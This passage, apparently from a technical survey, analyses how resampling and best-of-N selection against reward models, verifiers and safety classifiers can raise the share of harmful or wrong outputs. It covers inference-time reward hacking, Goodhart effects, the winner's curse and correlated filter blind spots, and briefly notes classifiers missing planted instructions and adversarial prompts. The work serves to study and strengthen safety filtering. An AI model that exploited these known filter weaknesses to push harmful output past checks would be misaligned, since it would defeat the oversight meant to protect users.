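With the first filter, the developer generates three times as many attempts and gains nothing, while with the second, the error rate falls from 57% to 12%. No measurement at the lenient threshold could have distinguished the two filters. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever accuracy a developer has observed up to some budget, some filters consistent with it later fall to zero accuracy and others rise to 100%. Even if the curve is concave, so that tightening the threshold never hurts, the observations usually can't distinguish a filter that will improve no further from one that will reach 100%.

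Their experiments show a milder version of the same effect. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered the questions in GSM8K, and two larger models from the same family acted as filters by scoring the answers from 0 to 10. The two filters gave the same accuracy with few attempts, but noticeably different accuracy with more. The researchers also predicted the accuracy on individual questions from the ROC curve, and the predictions matched closely. However, they estimated the curves from the same 1,000 answers per question that they used to simulate the filtering, so the match confirms the algebra but doesn't show that anyone could forecast the result from a separate sample.

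For a safety filter, the end of the curve near the origin, where the slope matters most, depends on the harmful candidates that the filter scores as safest. These candidates are the rarest in any test set, so the slope is hardest to measure there.

### Weaker generators and the price of a mistake

The best-known evidence for the ceiling comes from 2024, when Stroebl and colleagues tested models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the filter and a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether programs were correct. A program that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones counted as a miss. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

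Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task on the first benchmark and 50 on the second. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several weak models, the passing programs were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. Even unlimited resampling can't bring such a model up to GPT-4o's level, because it can't raise accuracy above that of the model's passing programs. The effect came largely from the tasks with poor tests.

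Iyengar repeated the comparison in 2026 but measured the miss rate, which is the share of wrong programs that passed the tests. Stroebl and colleagues had measured how many of the passing programs were wrong, as a share. On the original HumanEval tests, the miss rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication, although the different measure makes the trend seem at first to go the other way.

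A stronger model's mistakes can be much harder to catch even when its filtered output is safer. Suppose a weak model's programs are right 10% of the time and a strong model's 87%, and the tests pass every correct program. If the tests also pass 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs and 31% of the strong model's, then about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 4% of the strong model's. The strong model's output is safer because it makes far fewer mistakes. A change to the generator that made mistakes harder to catch without making them rarer would make the output riskier.

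The 2026 study also refines the earlier result for filters that give scores. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed the wrong answers of a 70-billion-parameter model more often than those of an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared, with only 9 of the 19 still passing the larger model's wrong answers more often. The larger model's answers had been getting higher scores whether they were right or wrong. A developer can correct for this by resetting the threshold whenever the generator changes, but not if the filter is a set of pass-or-fail tests, which has no threshold. It would be prudent to reset the threshold after a change of temperature or prompt as well.

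Stroebl and colleagues also used their penalty for wrong programs to work out how many attempts are worthwhile. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computing. At high enough penalties it was zero, meaning the user should not ask the model at all. Extra attempts lose their value for the same reason with current coding agents, but these numbers won't carry over because the models are old and the tasks are short functions.

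### Answers that pass late

On a single task, an answer that passes the filter on the tenth attempt is no more likely to be wrong than one that passes on the first. Across many tasks, however, answers that pass on later attempts are wrong more often. Easy tasks mostly finish early, so the tasks left after several failures are mainly hard ones, on which a larger share of passing answers is wrong.

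Stroebl and colleagues model this with two levels of task difficulty, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and Llama solves them on 87% of attempts, compared with 13% for hard tasks. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. As a result, 4% of passing programs for easy tasks are wrong, as are 63% of those for hard tasks. These rates are the same on every attempt, but the mix of easy and hard tasks changes from one attempt to the next.

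| Attempt | Share of remaining tasks that are hard | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 16% |
| Second | 83% | 42% |
| Third | 97% | 58% |

Another attempt is worthwhile only while the share in the last column is below 1/(1 + c), where c is the harm from a wrong program divided by the benefit of a correct one. If the harm and benefit are equal, the limit is 50%, so two attempts are best. If c is 4, the limit is 20%, which allows one attempt, and if c is 10, it is 9%, which allows none.

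Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, checked the rise by hand. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the answer key. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get an accepted solution, leaving out those on which every attempt in the batch succeeded. Three mathematicians with doctorates then judged 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group each came from.

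| Attempts needed | Accepted solutions judged false |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

Most of these errors must be in the reasoning, since the final answers had already matched the answer key. With 100 solutions per group, the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but a rise from 28% to 49% is very unlikely to be chance. Two language models judged larger samples and found far fewer false solutions, but the rate they found also roughly doubled from the first group to the last.

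Rao and colleagues prove that the rise must occur if the filter misses false answers at the same rate on every task and task difficulty varies in the way they assume. In their model, the share of false answers among those that first pass on attempt N approaches 100% as N grows, because some tasks are practically impossible for the generator and the only answers left to pass are false ones that the filter misses. Real miss rates vary by task. Iyengar found that a language model judging software patches was more lenient on easy issues, which would make the rise less steep.

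In the most extreme case, the filter blocks correct solutions and accepts only false ones, so additional attempts can only do harm. Rao and colleagues created such tasks by replacing 20% of the answers in the key with "0". The system found solutions matching the false answers 4.3% of the time with two attempts per problem and 28.1% of the time with sixteen.

None of these studies measured whether dangerous candidates behave the same way, but a simple calculation suggests that they would. Suppose that 99% of requests are ordinary and produce harmful candidates 0.1% of the time, while the other 1% are risky and produce them 50% of the time. For both kinds of request, the filter passes 5% of harmful candidates and 95% of good ones. A candidate that passes on the first attempt then has a 0.03% chance of being harmful. After two blocked attempts, the request is about as likely to be risky as ordinary,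 and a candidate that passes on the third attempt has a 1.7% chance of being harmful, more than fifty times as high. A system that resamples automatically after a block ignores this information. It could instead use a stricter threshold after each block, or stop after the second and ask a person.

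## Filters that pick the highest score

Drawing more candidates for a task can make each answer the system uses riskier with best-of-N, but not with an accept-or-reject filter. With best-of-N, every extra candidate raises the score needed to win, so the remaining risk depends on which candidates get extreme scores.

### The factor-N bound

If each candidate drawn from the proposal distribution has probability q of belonging to any given set, such as the set of harmful candidates, then best-of-N uses a member of that set with probability at most N × q. This is because best-of-N can use a member only if at least one of the N candidates is in the set, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If the candidates are independent, the coverage formula gives the exact limit, 1 − (1 − q)^N, which is slightly lower.

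The proof doesn't use the scores, so the bound also covers a majority vote, a judging model or a person choosing from the pool. It also holds for spaced-out pools, since it doesn't require the candidates to be independent. The bound limits the benefit as well as the harm. For example, if a brilliant fix turns up once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-64 can output it at most 6.4% of the time. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the bound to limit the damage that a filter's errors can do.

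Many papers instead measure selection pressure by the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes each output, averaged over the system's outputs. For best-of-N, it is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.2 for N = 64, according to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). Because it is an average, rare candidates have little effect on it. If harmful candidates go from 0.01% of the proposal distribution to 0.64% of the outputs, they contribute less than 0.03 of that 3.2.

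### Where harmful candidates rank

How close the risk comes to the bound depends on how the filter scores the harmful candidates. Suppose the harm share is 0.01% and N is 64. If harmful candidates outscore all others, the system uses one whenever the pool contains one, which happens 0.64% of the time. If their scores are distributed like the other candidates' scores, the risk stays at 0.01%. If they score lowest, the system uses one only when all 64 candidates are harmful, which practically never happens.

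The table adds two intermediate cases, in which harmful candidates outscore 99% or 90% of the others.

| Score of the harmful candidates | Residual risk, N = 4 | N = 64 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of all | 0.04% | 0.64% | 9.5% |
| 99th percentile | 0.039% | 0.34% | 0.0004% |
| 90th percentile | 0.029% | 0.0008% | practically 0 |
| Spread like the others | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Lowest of all | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

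At the 99th percentile, the risk rises until N is about 100 and then falls, because a larger pool usually contains a higher-scoring candidate. With 64 candidates, selection favours those above roughly the 94th percentile and works against those below it.

A filter can therefore catch most harmful candidates and still raise the risk. Suppose it gives most harmful candidates the lowest score but gives the ones it misses the highest. Best-of-64 is then riskier than using a single random candidate if the filter misses more than 1 in 64 harmful candidates. The same can happen when a system applies filters in sequence. A safety classifier that passes 5% of harmful candidates and 95% of harmless ones divides the odds of harm by 19. If the system then picks the most useful of 64 candidates that passed, and the remaining harmful ones look the most useful, that step multiplies the risk by up to 64,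 so the result can be more than three times as risky as no filtering.

In the logout example, a judge that rewards speed might well rank the fix that leaves sessions open (D) first. Best-of-4 would then use D 19% of the time, compared with 5% for a single attempt.

### Precision at the top

Iyengar gives an exact formula for the probability that the highest-scoring candidate is correct. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, Y the score of a randomly chosen correct one, and H(y) the share of all candidates that score below y. For independent candidates without tied scores,

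success = N × p × average of H(Y)^(N−1)

The factor N appears because any of the N candidates could win. Each candidate is correct with probability p, and it wins only if the other N − 1 score lower, which has probability H(Y)^(N−1). As N grows, this probability shrinks towards zero except for scores at the very top. In the limit, the success rate equals the share of correct answers among the top-scoring candidates, and the filter's accuracy at lower scores has no effect.

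Suppose a filter gives only three scores. Half of the candidates score low, and 10% of those are correct. Another 49% score medium, and 80% of those are correct. The last 1% score high, but only 30% of those are correct, and the rest are wrong answers that look convincing. The table compares two ways of using these scores. Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score and breaks ties at random. An accept-or-reject filter picks at random among all candidates that score medium or high.

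| Candidates | Best-of-N is correct | Accept-or-reject is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 40% |
| 4 | 74% | 74% |
| 8 | 76% | 79% |
| 16 | 73% | 79% |
| 64 | 56% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 79% |

Both methods use the same scores. The accept-or-reject filter does better with large pools because it treats medium and high scores alike, and the difference between them is misleading here. If 95% of the high scorers were correct, best-of-N would do better. Iyengar calls the choice an empirical question.

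His data contain an example of each outcome. The scores came from Weaver, which combines many weaker verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, picking the candidate with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, the set of hard science questions, the same method gave about 43%, less than the 46–49% from a single call to a judge.

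### The winner's curse

In an auction for an item worth the same to everyone, the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated its value, which economists call the winner's curse. A precise bidder rarely wins. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that a bidder with a perfect estimate would beat nine others only about once in 500 auctions, because all nine would have to guess too low.

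The same thing happens when one filter scores N candidates of differing quality. Let V be the variance of the filter's error, λ the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality, and m the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, the winner's score overstates its quality by an average of √(V(1 − λ)) × m. If quality and error each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best of 16 candidates has an average score of 2.5 and an average quality of 1.25. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3.

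In this example, the true value grew along with the overstatement, so the winner's curse alone doesn't make best-of-N harmful. But it does make the winning score a bad estimate of the winner's value, which matters if the developer reads a high score as evidence of safety.

The overstatement is worse for harmful candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers systems that modify themselves and keep a change if it measures as an improvement. If a change makes performance worse by an amount e, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e, the change passes about 16% of the time. When it passes, the error averages 1.53e, so the harmful change looks, on average, like a gain of 0.53e.

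### Four shapes of true value

True value can also fall as N grows. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to establish which patterns are possible. They replace each candidate's proxy score with its rank u, the share of candidates that score lower. A single random candidate is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1. The rank of a best-of-N winner has probability density N × u^(N−1), which piles up near 1 as N grows. If r(u) is the average true value of candidates at rank u, the average true value of the output is

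f(N) = ∫ r(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The theorem covers any method, including best-of-N, whose choices move steadily towards higher ranks, in a precise sense, as selection pressure rises. It shows that if true value is bounded, f either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose true value is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the ranking and in the top 1%, and 0 everywhere else. The average true value of the output is then 0.41 with one candidate, 0.63 with three, 0.29 with 25 and 0.99 with 500, so it rises, falls and rises again. The proof wrongly applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with N. The conclusion holds if r changes direction at most once along the ranking, which gives four shapes.

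| True value from the lowest rank to the highest | Effect of a larger N | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Output keeps improving | monotonic improvement |
| Rises, then falls | Output improves, then gets worse | reward hacking |
| Falls, then rises | Output gets worse, then improves | reward grokking |
| Falls | Output gets worse from the start | immediate decline |

If the turn comes early in the ranking, the initial phase in the two middle rows may be missing, because even a single random candidate may already be past the best or worst point. If the turn comes very late, small pools rarely reach it. For example, if true value falls only in the top 0.1% of ranks, a pool of 16 includes a candidate from that region in 1.6% of cases, so a developer who tests up to 16 candidates will probably see only improvement.

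Khalaf and colleagues produced the second shape in two ways. In one experiment, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and rigged the proxy score so that, among the top scorers, a higher score meant a lower true value. True value rose and then fell, as the rigging ensured. Even when the rigging affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N, which favours high scores but doesn't always take the highest, achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-N from around 50 candidates.

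The other experiment is better evidence because nobody designed the errors. The researchers trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, in some runs with 25% of the labels wrong, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. The rise and fall appeared again in some of these runs. However, the larger reward model also served as the measure of true value, and no people judged the responses. The experiment therefore tested whether a small model's scores would mislead by a larger model's standards.

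### Average error and rare good answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much can go wrong when the filter is accurate on average. They measure its error, ε², as the average squared difference between proxy score and true value over the generator's candidates. They then compare the system's output with that of a better target system, which need not exist. Their *coverage coefficient* C measures how much likelier the target's answers are under the target than under the generator, averaged over those answers:

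C = average of (probability under the target ÷ probability under the generator)

Suppose the target gives only good answers, in the same relative proportions as the generator. If 1% of the generator's candidates are good, C is 100, and if 10% are good, C is 10. A large coefficient therefore means poor coverage. The coefficient describes the proposal distribution, unlike coverage as defined earlier, which describes a pool.

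Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case every selection method, even with unlimited computing, falls short of the target by at least a quarter of √(C × ε²). This is because rare answers count for little in an average, so a filter can do well on typical candidates and still be useless on the few that the developer wants to find. If good answers make up 1% of candidates and the filter scores only those wrong, each by a full point, ε² is 0.01. With C at 100, C × ε² equals 1, and the worst-case loss is at least a quarter of a point.

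For best-of-N they prove that, once N is large enough compared with C, the shortfall is at most a constant times

B × C × log(B/ε²) / N + √(N × ε²)

where B is the highest possible true value. The part with N underneath is the cost of not finding a good answer, and it shrinks as the pool grows. The square root is the cost of trusting the filter, and it follows from the factor-N bound. No candidate becomes more than N times as likely after selection, so the average squared error among the outputs is at most N × ε², and the average error is at most the square root of that. The two costs balance when N is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Reducing ε to a tenth of its size would raise the best N by a factor of only about 4.6.

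This bound is a worst case. Best-of-N comes close to it when the filter's errors are concentrated in about one candidate in N and all of them inflate the score. If the errors are rarer, the damage is much smaller. For example, if 0.01% of candidates are harmful and the filter overscores each by one point, the bound at N = 64 is √(64 × 0.0001) = 0.08, but the average error among the outputs can't exceed 0.0064. Huang and colleagues prove that, for every N above a small minimum, some combination of generator, filter and true value makes best-of-N lose about as much as the bound allows. When they tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a general-purpose reward model as the filter, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the proxy score kept climbing. They propose a method that avoids this decline by treating uncertain scores pessimistically.

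Sriraman and Block object to how this analysis measures performance, because many reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of answers and there may be no true numerical value to estimate. They instead judge a system by its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against an ordinary candidate, and the filter by how often it orders a pair wrongly. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method, up to a logarithmic factor, but it still gets worse when N is too large.

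This objection is strong for everyday chat, and it helps explain why best-of-N stays popular, but it is weaker for safety. A catastrophic answer counts as one lost comparison in a win rate, the same as a slightly clumsy answer that loses, so a system could have an excellent win rate and still produce rare disasters at an unacceptable rate.

### More good answers and more scoring errors

Widening the proposal distribution can lower C by making good answers more common, but it can also raise ε² by adding candidates that the filter scores inaccurately. A developer who tracks only whether the pool contains a good answer will see the improvement but miss the scoring errors.

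Suppose the filter ranks excellent candidates above ordinary ones but ranks a few harmful ones above both. Excellent candidates make up 1% of the narrow distribution and 5% of the wide one. These harmful candidates make up 0.01% of the narrow distribution and 0.1% of the wide one.

| Candidates | Narrow: excellent used | Narrow: harmful used | Wide: excellent used | Wide: harmful used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
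| 16 | 15% | 0.16% | 55% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 47% | 0.64% | 90% | 6.2% |
| 256 | 90% | 2.5% | 77% | 23% |

At 64 candidates, widening the distribution almost doubles the chance of an excellent output, to 90%, but multiplies the risk by nearly ten, to 6.2%. It is fairer to compare the distributions at equal benefit. The narrow one also reaches 90% with 256 candidates, at a risk of 2.5%. It is safer because widening made excellent candidates five times as common but top-scoring harmful ones ten times as common. If those figures were reversed, the wide distribution would be safer at equal benefit and would still need fewer candidates. With the wide distribution, a pool of 256 also has a lower chance of an excellent output and a higher risk than a pool of 64.

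### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether very high scores can be trusted depends on how often the filter makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a proxy score, such as the filter's, as the true value plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x as x grows. Errors that follow a bell curve are light-tailed.

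Most of the paper concerns training, but two of its theorems describe something close to best-of-N. Both concern the average true value of candidates whose scores exceed a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit, and both assume that the error is independent of true value. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger technical sense) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the average falls back to that of unselected candidates. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

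Suppose a candidate has a score of 10, which is the sum of its true value and an error. If both follow a standard bell curve, a value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10, so a high score is good evidence of quality. But if value still follows that curve and the probability of a large error falls only with the fourth power of its size, a value of 0 with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as a value of 5 with an error of 5.

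If the filter's errors are independent, selection at worst has no effect, and harmful candidates are as common among the outputs as in the proposal distribution. This is the middle case of the three above. Best-of-N can do worse than a random pick in the limit only if the errors depend on the kind of candidate being scored.

The weakest assumption in the optimistic case is also that the filter's errors are independent of the candidates' quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the filter scores very good and very bad candidates perfectly but makes bell-curve errors, with a variance of 4, on those within one standard deviation of average quality. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet almost all extremely high scores go to middling candidates, because only they get large errors. The paper gives 0, the overall average, as the limit of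 the selected candidates' average true value as the score threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because the best middling candidates need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but either way the average true value stops growing.

Tests of actual reward models suggest, but don't prove, that their errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues used a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Earlier experiments had found that heavy optimization lowers true value anyway, so the researchers suspect that the errors depend on true value.

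*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out a simple form of such dependence. Suppose the scores of correct answers and of wrong answers both follow bell curves, and correct answers score higher on average. If the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, best-of-N improves at first and then gets worse, although nothing is heavy-tailed. The paper estimates the pool size at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one as

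exp(gap² / (2 × difference in spread²))

where the gap is between the two average scores and the spreads are standard deviations. With a gap of 1, a difference in spread of 0.25 gives about 3,000 candidates, and a difference of 0.5 gives about 7. The formula relies on a rough approximation. For pools with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the expected highest scores actually cross at about 20,000 and 27 of each kind. Both versions are extremely sensitive to the spread of the wrong answers, which is something that widening the proposal distribution could easily increase.

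*Whether or Where?* (2026) confirmed the role of the tails by simulating many error distributions with pools of up to 512 candidates. The true value of the selected candidate never began to fall as the pool grew when errors followed a bell curve or a Laplace distribution, whose tails thin out exponentially. It clearly did fall with the heaviest tails, at every level of correlation tested, although higher correlation made the fall smaller. With errors that were technically heavy-tailed but close to a bell curve, true value was still rising at 512 candidates, even though the theory predicts an eventual decline. A developer who sees steady gains up to a few hundred candidates therefore can't rule out heavy tails.

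### A reversal at 400 candidates

The decline was known well before this theory. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution to a GSM8K problem was correct. The system generated many solutions to each problem and used the one the verifier scored highest. Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem, then fell. The researchers suggested that the risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly eventually outweighed the benefits of a wider search. They used 100 solutions in most tests, which captured most of the gain.

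Later work found that a verifier can worsen results much earlier if it also steers the search, rather than only scoring finished candidates as in best-of-N. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) used verifiers to discard unpromising solutions after each step, and compared this with generating the same number of complete solutions without a verifier. They counted the problems for which at least one solution was correct. On GSM8K, search guided by one type of verifier led by more than 20 percentage points with a single solution, but had fallen behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On the harder MATH problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32. Of the failed searches they analysed with another type of verifier, 77–89% had found a promising path that the verifier then discarded.

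Newer verifiers handle large numbers of candidates better. *AgentV-RL* (2026) tests best-of-N selection with verifiers that check an answer in several steps. With one based on a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 73.8% with 32 candidates to 76.2% with 64 and 79.0% with 128. With Math-Shepherd, an older verifier, accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at 66.6% throughout, and accuracy on a set of Chinese university entrance questions fell from 43.1% to 39.3%. With a version of the new verifier based on an older model, accuracy on MATH-500 barely rose, so checking in several steps doesn't remove the problem by itself. The tests also stopped at 128 candidates, well short of the 400 at which accuracy with the 2021 verifier began to fall, so the better verifiers may only delay the decline.

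## Why filters miss unusual candidates

A filter's measured miss rate is an average over the harmful candidates in the developer's test. Widening the proposal distribution can change the mix of harmful candidates, and so change the miss rate, even if the filter treats each kind of candidate exactly as before. A developer who measured the rate before widening the distribution may therefore be relying on a number that is no longer accurate.

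Suppose a filter misses 2% of familiar harmful candidates, which resemble its training and test cases, and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If a share w of the harmful candidates is unfamiliar, then

miss rate = (1 − w) × 2% + w × 40%

The table counts harmful candidates per 100,000 before and after a change of prompt that makes the generator more adventurous.

| Distribution | Familiar harmful | Unfamiliar harmful | Harmful that pass | Miss rate |
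|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 95 | 5 | 3.9 | 3.9% |
| Wide | 100 | 100 | 42 | 21% |

Widening the range of candidates doubles the share that are harmful, but multiplies the number of harmful candidates that pass the filter by almost eleven. A developer who still relied on the old miss rate would expect about 8 to pass, when 42 actually do. The original test would have given little warning of this, because only about 5% of harmful candidates from the narrow distribution are unfamiliar.

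Published miss rates depend on the test cases in the same way. *Veritas* (2026) describes a program that writes automatic checks for the work of AI agents. On 33 command-line tasks, its checks missed 3% of attempts that did nothing and 11% of attempts that researchers made by cutting or corrupting a correct solution. The checks also failed to accept 55% of the correct reference solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports a miss rate of 2.0% for one mathematics reward model, but the wrong answers in that test were also artificially corrupted, and mistakes that a model makes naturally may be harder to catch.

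### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar text

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, missed 15% of a curated set of violations, with a false-alarm rate of 9%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an AI agent reads, the classifier missed 46%, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. A developer who tracked only false alarms would have seen almost no change. The benchmark has only 35 planted instructions, so the true miss rate could be 30% or 60%, but it is very unlikely to be 15%.

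*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested classifiers on published prompts and on new prompts that people wrote to get past classifiers. Accuracy was 57 points lower on the new prompts for the classifier that had done best on the published ones, but only 6.5 points lower for the classifier whose accuracy fell least. A generator that just becomes more varied doesn't aim at a filter's weaknesses, so these drops probably overstate the effect of a wider range of candidates, unless the system then selects for high scores.

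Filters don't always do much worse on unfamiliar topics. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) left some risk topics out of a classifier's training and tested it on them. Performance dropped notably only for copyright violations, where the classifier still caught 62.2% of the unsafe prompts.

Resetting a filter's threshold can repair only some of these failures. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) studied a score for how harmful a prompt is. In one test, after the researchers changed the harmless prompts they used to set the threshold, it caught 3% of harmful prompts, while the best possible threshold would have caught 25%. Resetting the threshold would recover that loss. Larger changes to the surface of the text could stop the score from ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, which no threshold can repair.

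Most of these tests used prompts, but a generate-and-filter system has to judge outputs. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set covering Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found classifiers weak at catching harmful responses to harmless-looking prompts. When the classifiers were also given a harmful prompt, they were more likely to label the response harmful, whether or not it was. This is a serious weakness when filtering a pool, because every candidate answers the same prompt. If a classifier relies on the prompt, in this case the request to fix the logout test, it can't distinguish the correct fix (A) from the one that leaves sessions open (D).

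### A penalty for atypical answers

If a filter's scores are least reliable for unusual candidates, the system can lower those scores. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this idea with best-of-N. They took the features that a reward model computes internally from an answer, and trained a second network to predict those features on ordinary answers from the generator. The second network predicts well for answers of that kind and badly for others, so its error measures how atypical an answer is. The system then uses the candidate with the highest

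adjusted score = reward score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method reverses a technique called curiosity, in which a learning agent earns a reward for the same kind of error and so explores unfamiliar situations.

A 3-billion-parameter model wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The researchers trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K but also tested it on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks.

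| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best pool size | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model, 512 candidates | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty, 512 candidates | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, 512 candidates | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, although accuracy still ended 1.5 points below its peak. On the other two benchmarks, picking the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward score, evidently because the reward model was too misleading to help.

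The choice of features mattered. When the second network learned to predict the features of a random, untrained network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. A more elaborate second network also did worse than a simple one, although it predicted the reward model's features more accurately. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the elaborate network also predicting the features of atypical answers too well.

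The penalty applies to unusual answers whether they are good or bad. In one example, it moved a long, wrong answer from first place out of 1,000 to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required format. But with λ at 0.8, an excellent answer with a reward score of 3 and a prediction error of 2 ends up with 1.4 and ranks below an ordinary answer that scores 1.5 and has no error. The researchers didn't measure how many unusual correct answers they lost this way, and their benchmarks could hardly have shown the loss, because an ordinary solution to a school problem is as good as an original one. The paper's proof that the penalty improves on best-of-N also assumes that the features that make an answer atypical add nothing to its true value, which excludes answers that are excellent because they are unusual.

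### Correct answers that a checker blocks

A filter can also keep a low miss rate on difficult material by blocking most of the good candidates. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a model with about 120 billion parameters to check mathematics answers from much smaller models. The checker had to quote the facts each solution relied on and confirm every condition its method required. It passed 86.7% of correct answers on GSM8K, 60.8% on MATH-500 and 25.0% on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Its miss rate never exceeded 5.2%.

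The researchers couldn't establish the cause. On JEEBench, the solutions the checker judged flawed tended to be shorter than those it judged sound, so the cause probably isn't that longer solutions give it more to object to. The form of the check seems to have contributed. When the same checker could reason freely and then pick an answer, accuracy on JEEBench was 36.7%, compared with 27.5% for the structured check and 24.0% for a majority vote.

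Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a similar pattern when they used 15 models as checkers. As problems got harder, the checkers recognized correct answers less often, but the rate at which they accepted wrong answers showed no clear trend. The checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, 39.1% of the cases in which they rejected a correct answer involved a mistake in the checker's own solution. A checker that works this way is likely to block correct answers it couldn't have found itself, and finding such answers is one of the main reasons to widen the distribution.

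### Several filters with the same blind spots

A second filter helps only if it catches harmful candidates that the first one misses. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful candidates and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. But if the same 10% get past every filter of this kind, adding more of them doesn't reduce the share that gets through.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out the cases in between. Each wrong candidate has its own probability α of passing a filter. After k filters, the share of wrong candidates that remain is the average of α^k, which is larger than the k-th power of the average α unless every wrong candidate has the same α. In Han's example, half of the candidates are wrong, and each filter passes 30% of the wrong ones and all of the correct ones. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.3 between two filters'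 verdicts on a wrong candidate.

| Filters | Passing answers that are wrong, independent errors | Passing answers that are wrong, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The first filter blocks 70% of the wrong answers. The fifth blocks only about 26% of those that reach it, because the earlier filters have already removed the easy cases. These figures come from an assumed distribution of α, not from real filters, but in general a developer can't tell how well five filters will work by testing one. If 5% of wrong answers pass every filter of this kind, at least 4.8% of the passing answers will be wrong however many filters the developer adds.

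Real filters also block some correct answers, so applying many in sequence can make the output worse. Han proves that adding filters eventually does so if, among the answers almost certain to pass, correct ones are sufficiently rare compared with wrong ones. A good but unusual answer with features that count against it in every filter is unlikely to pass ten of them.

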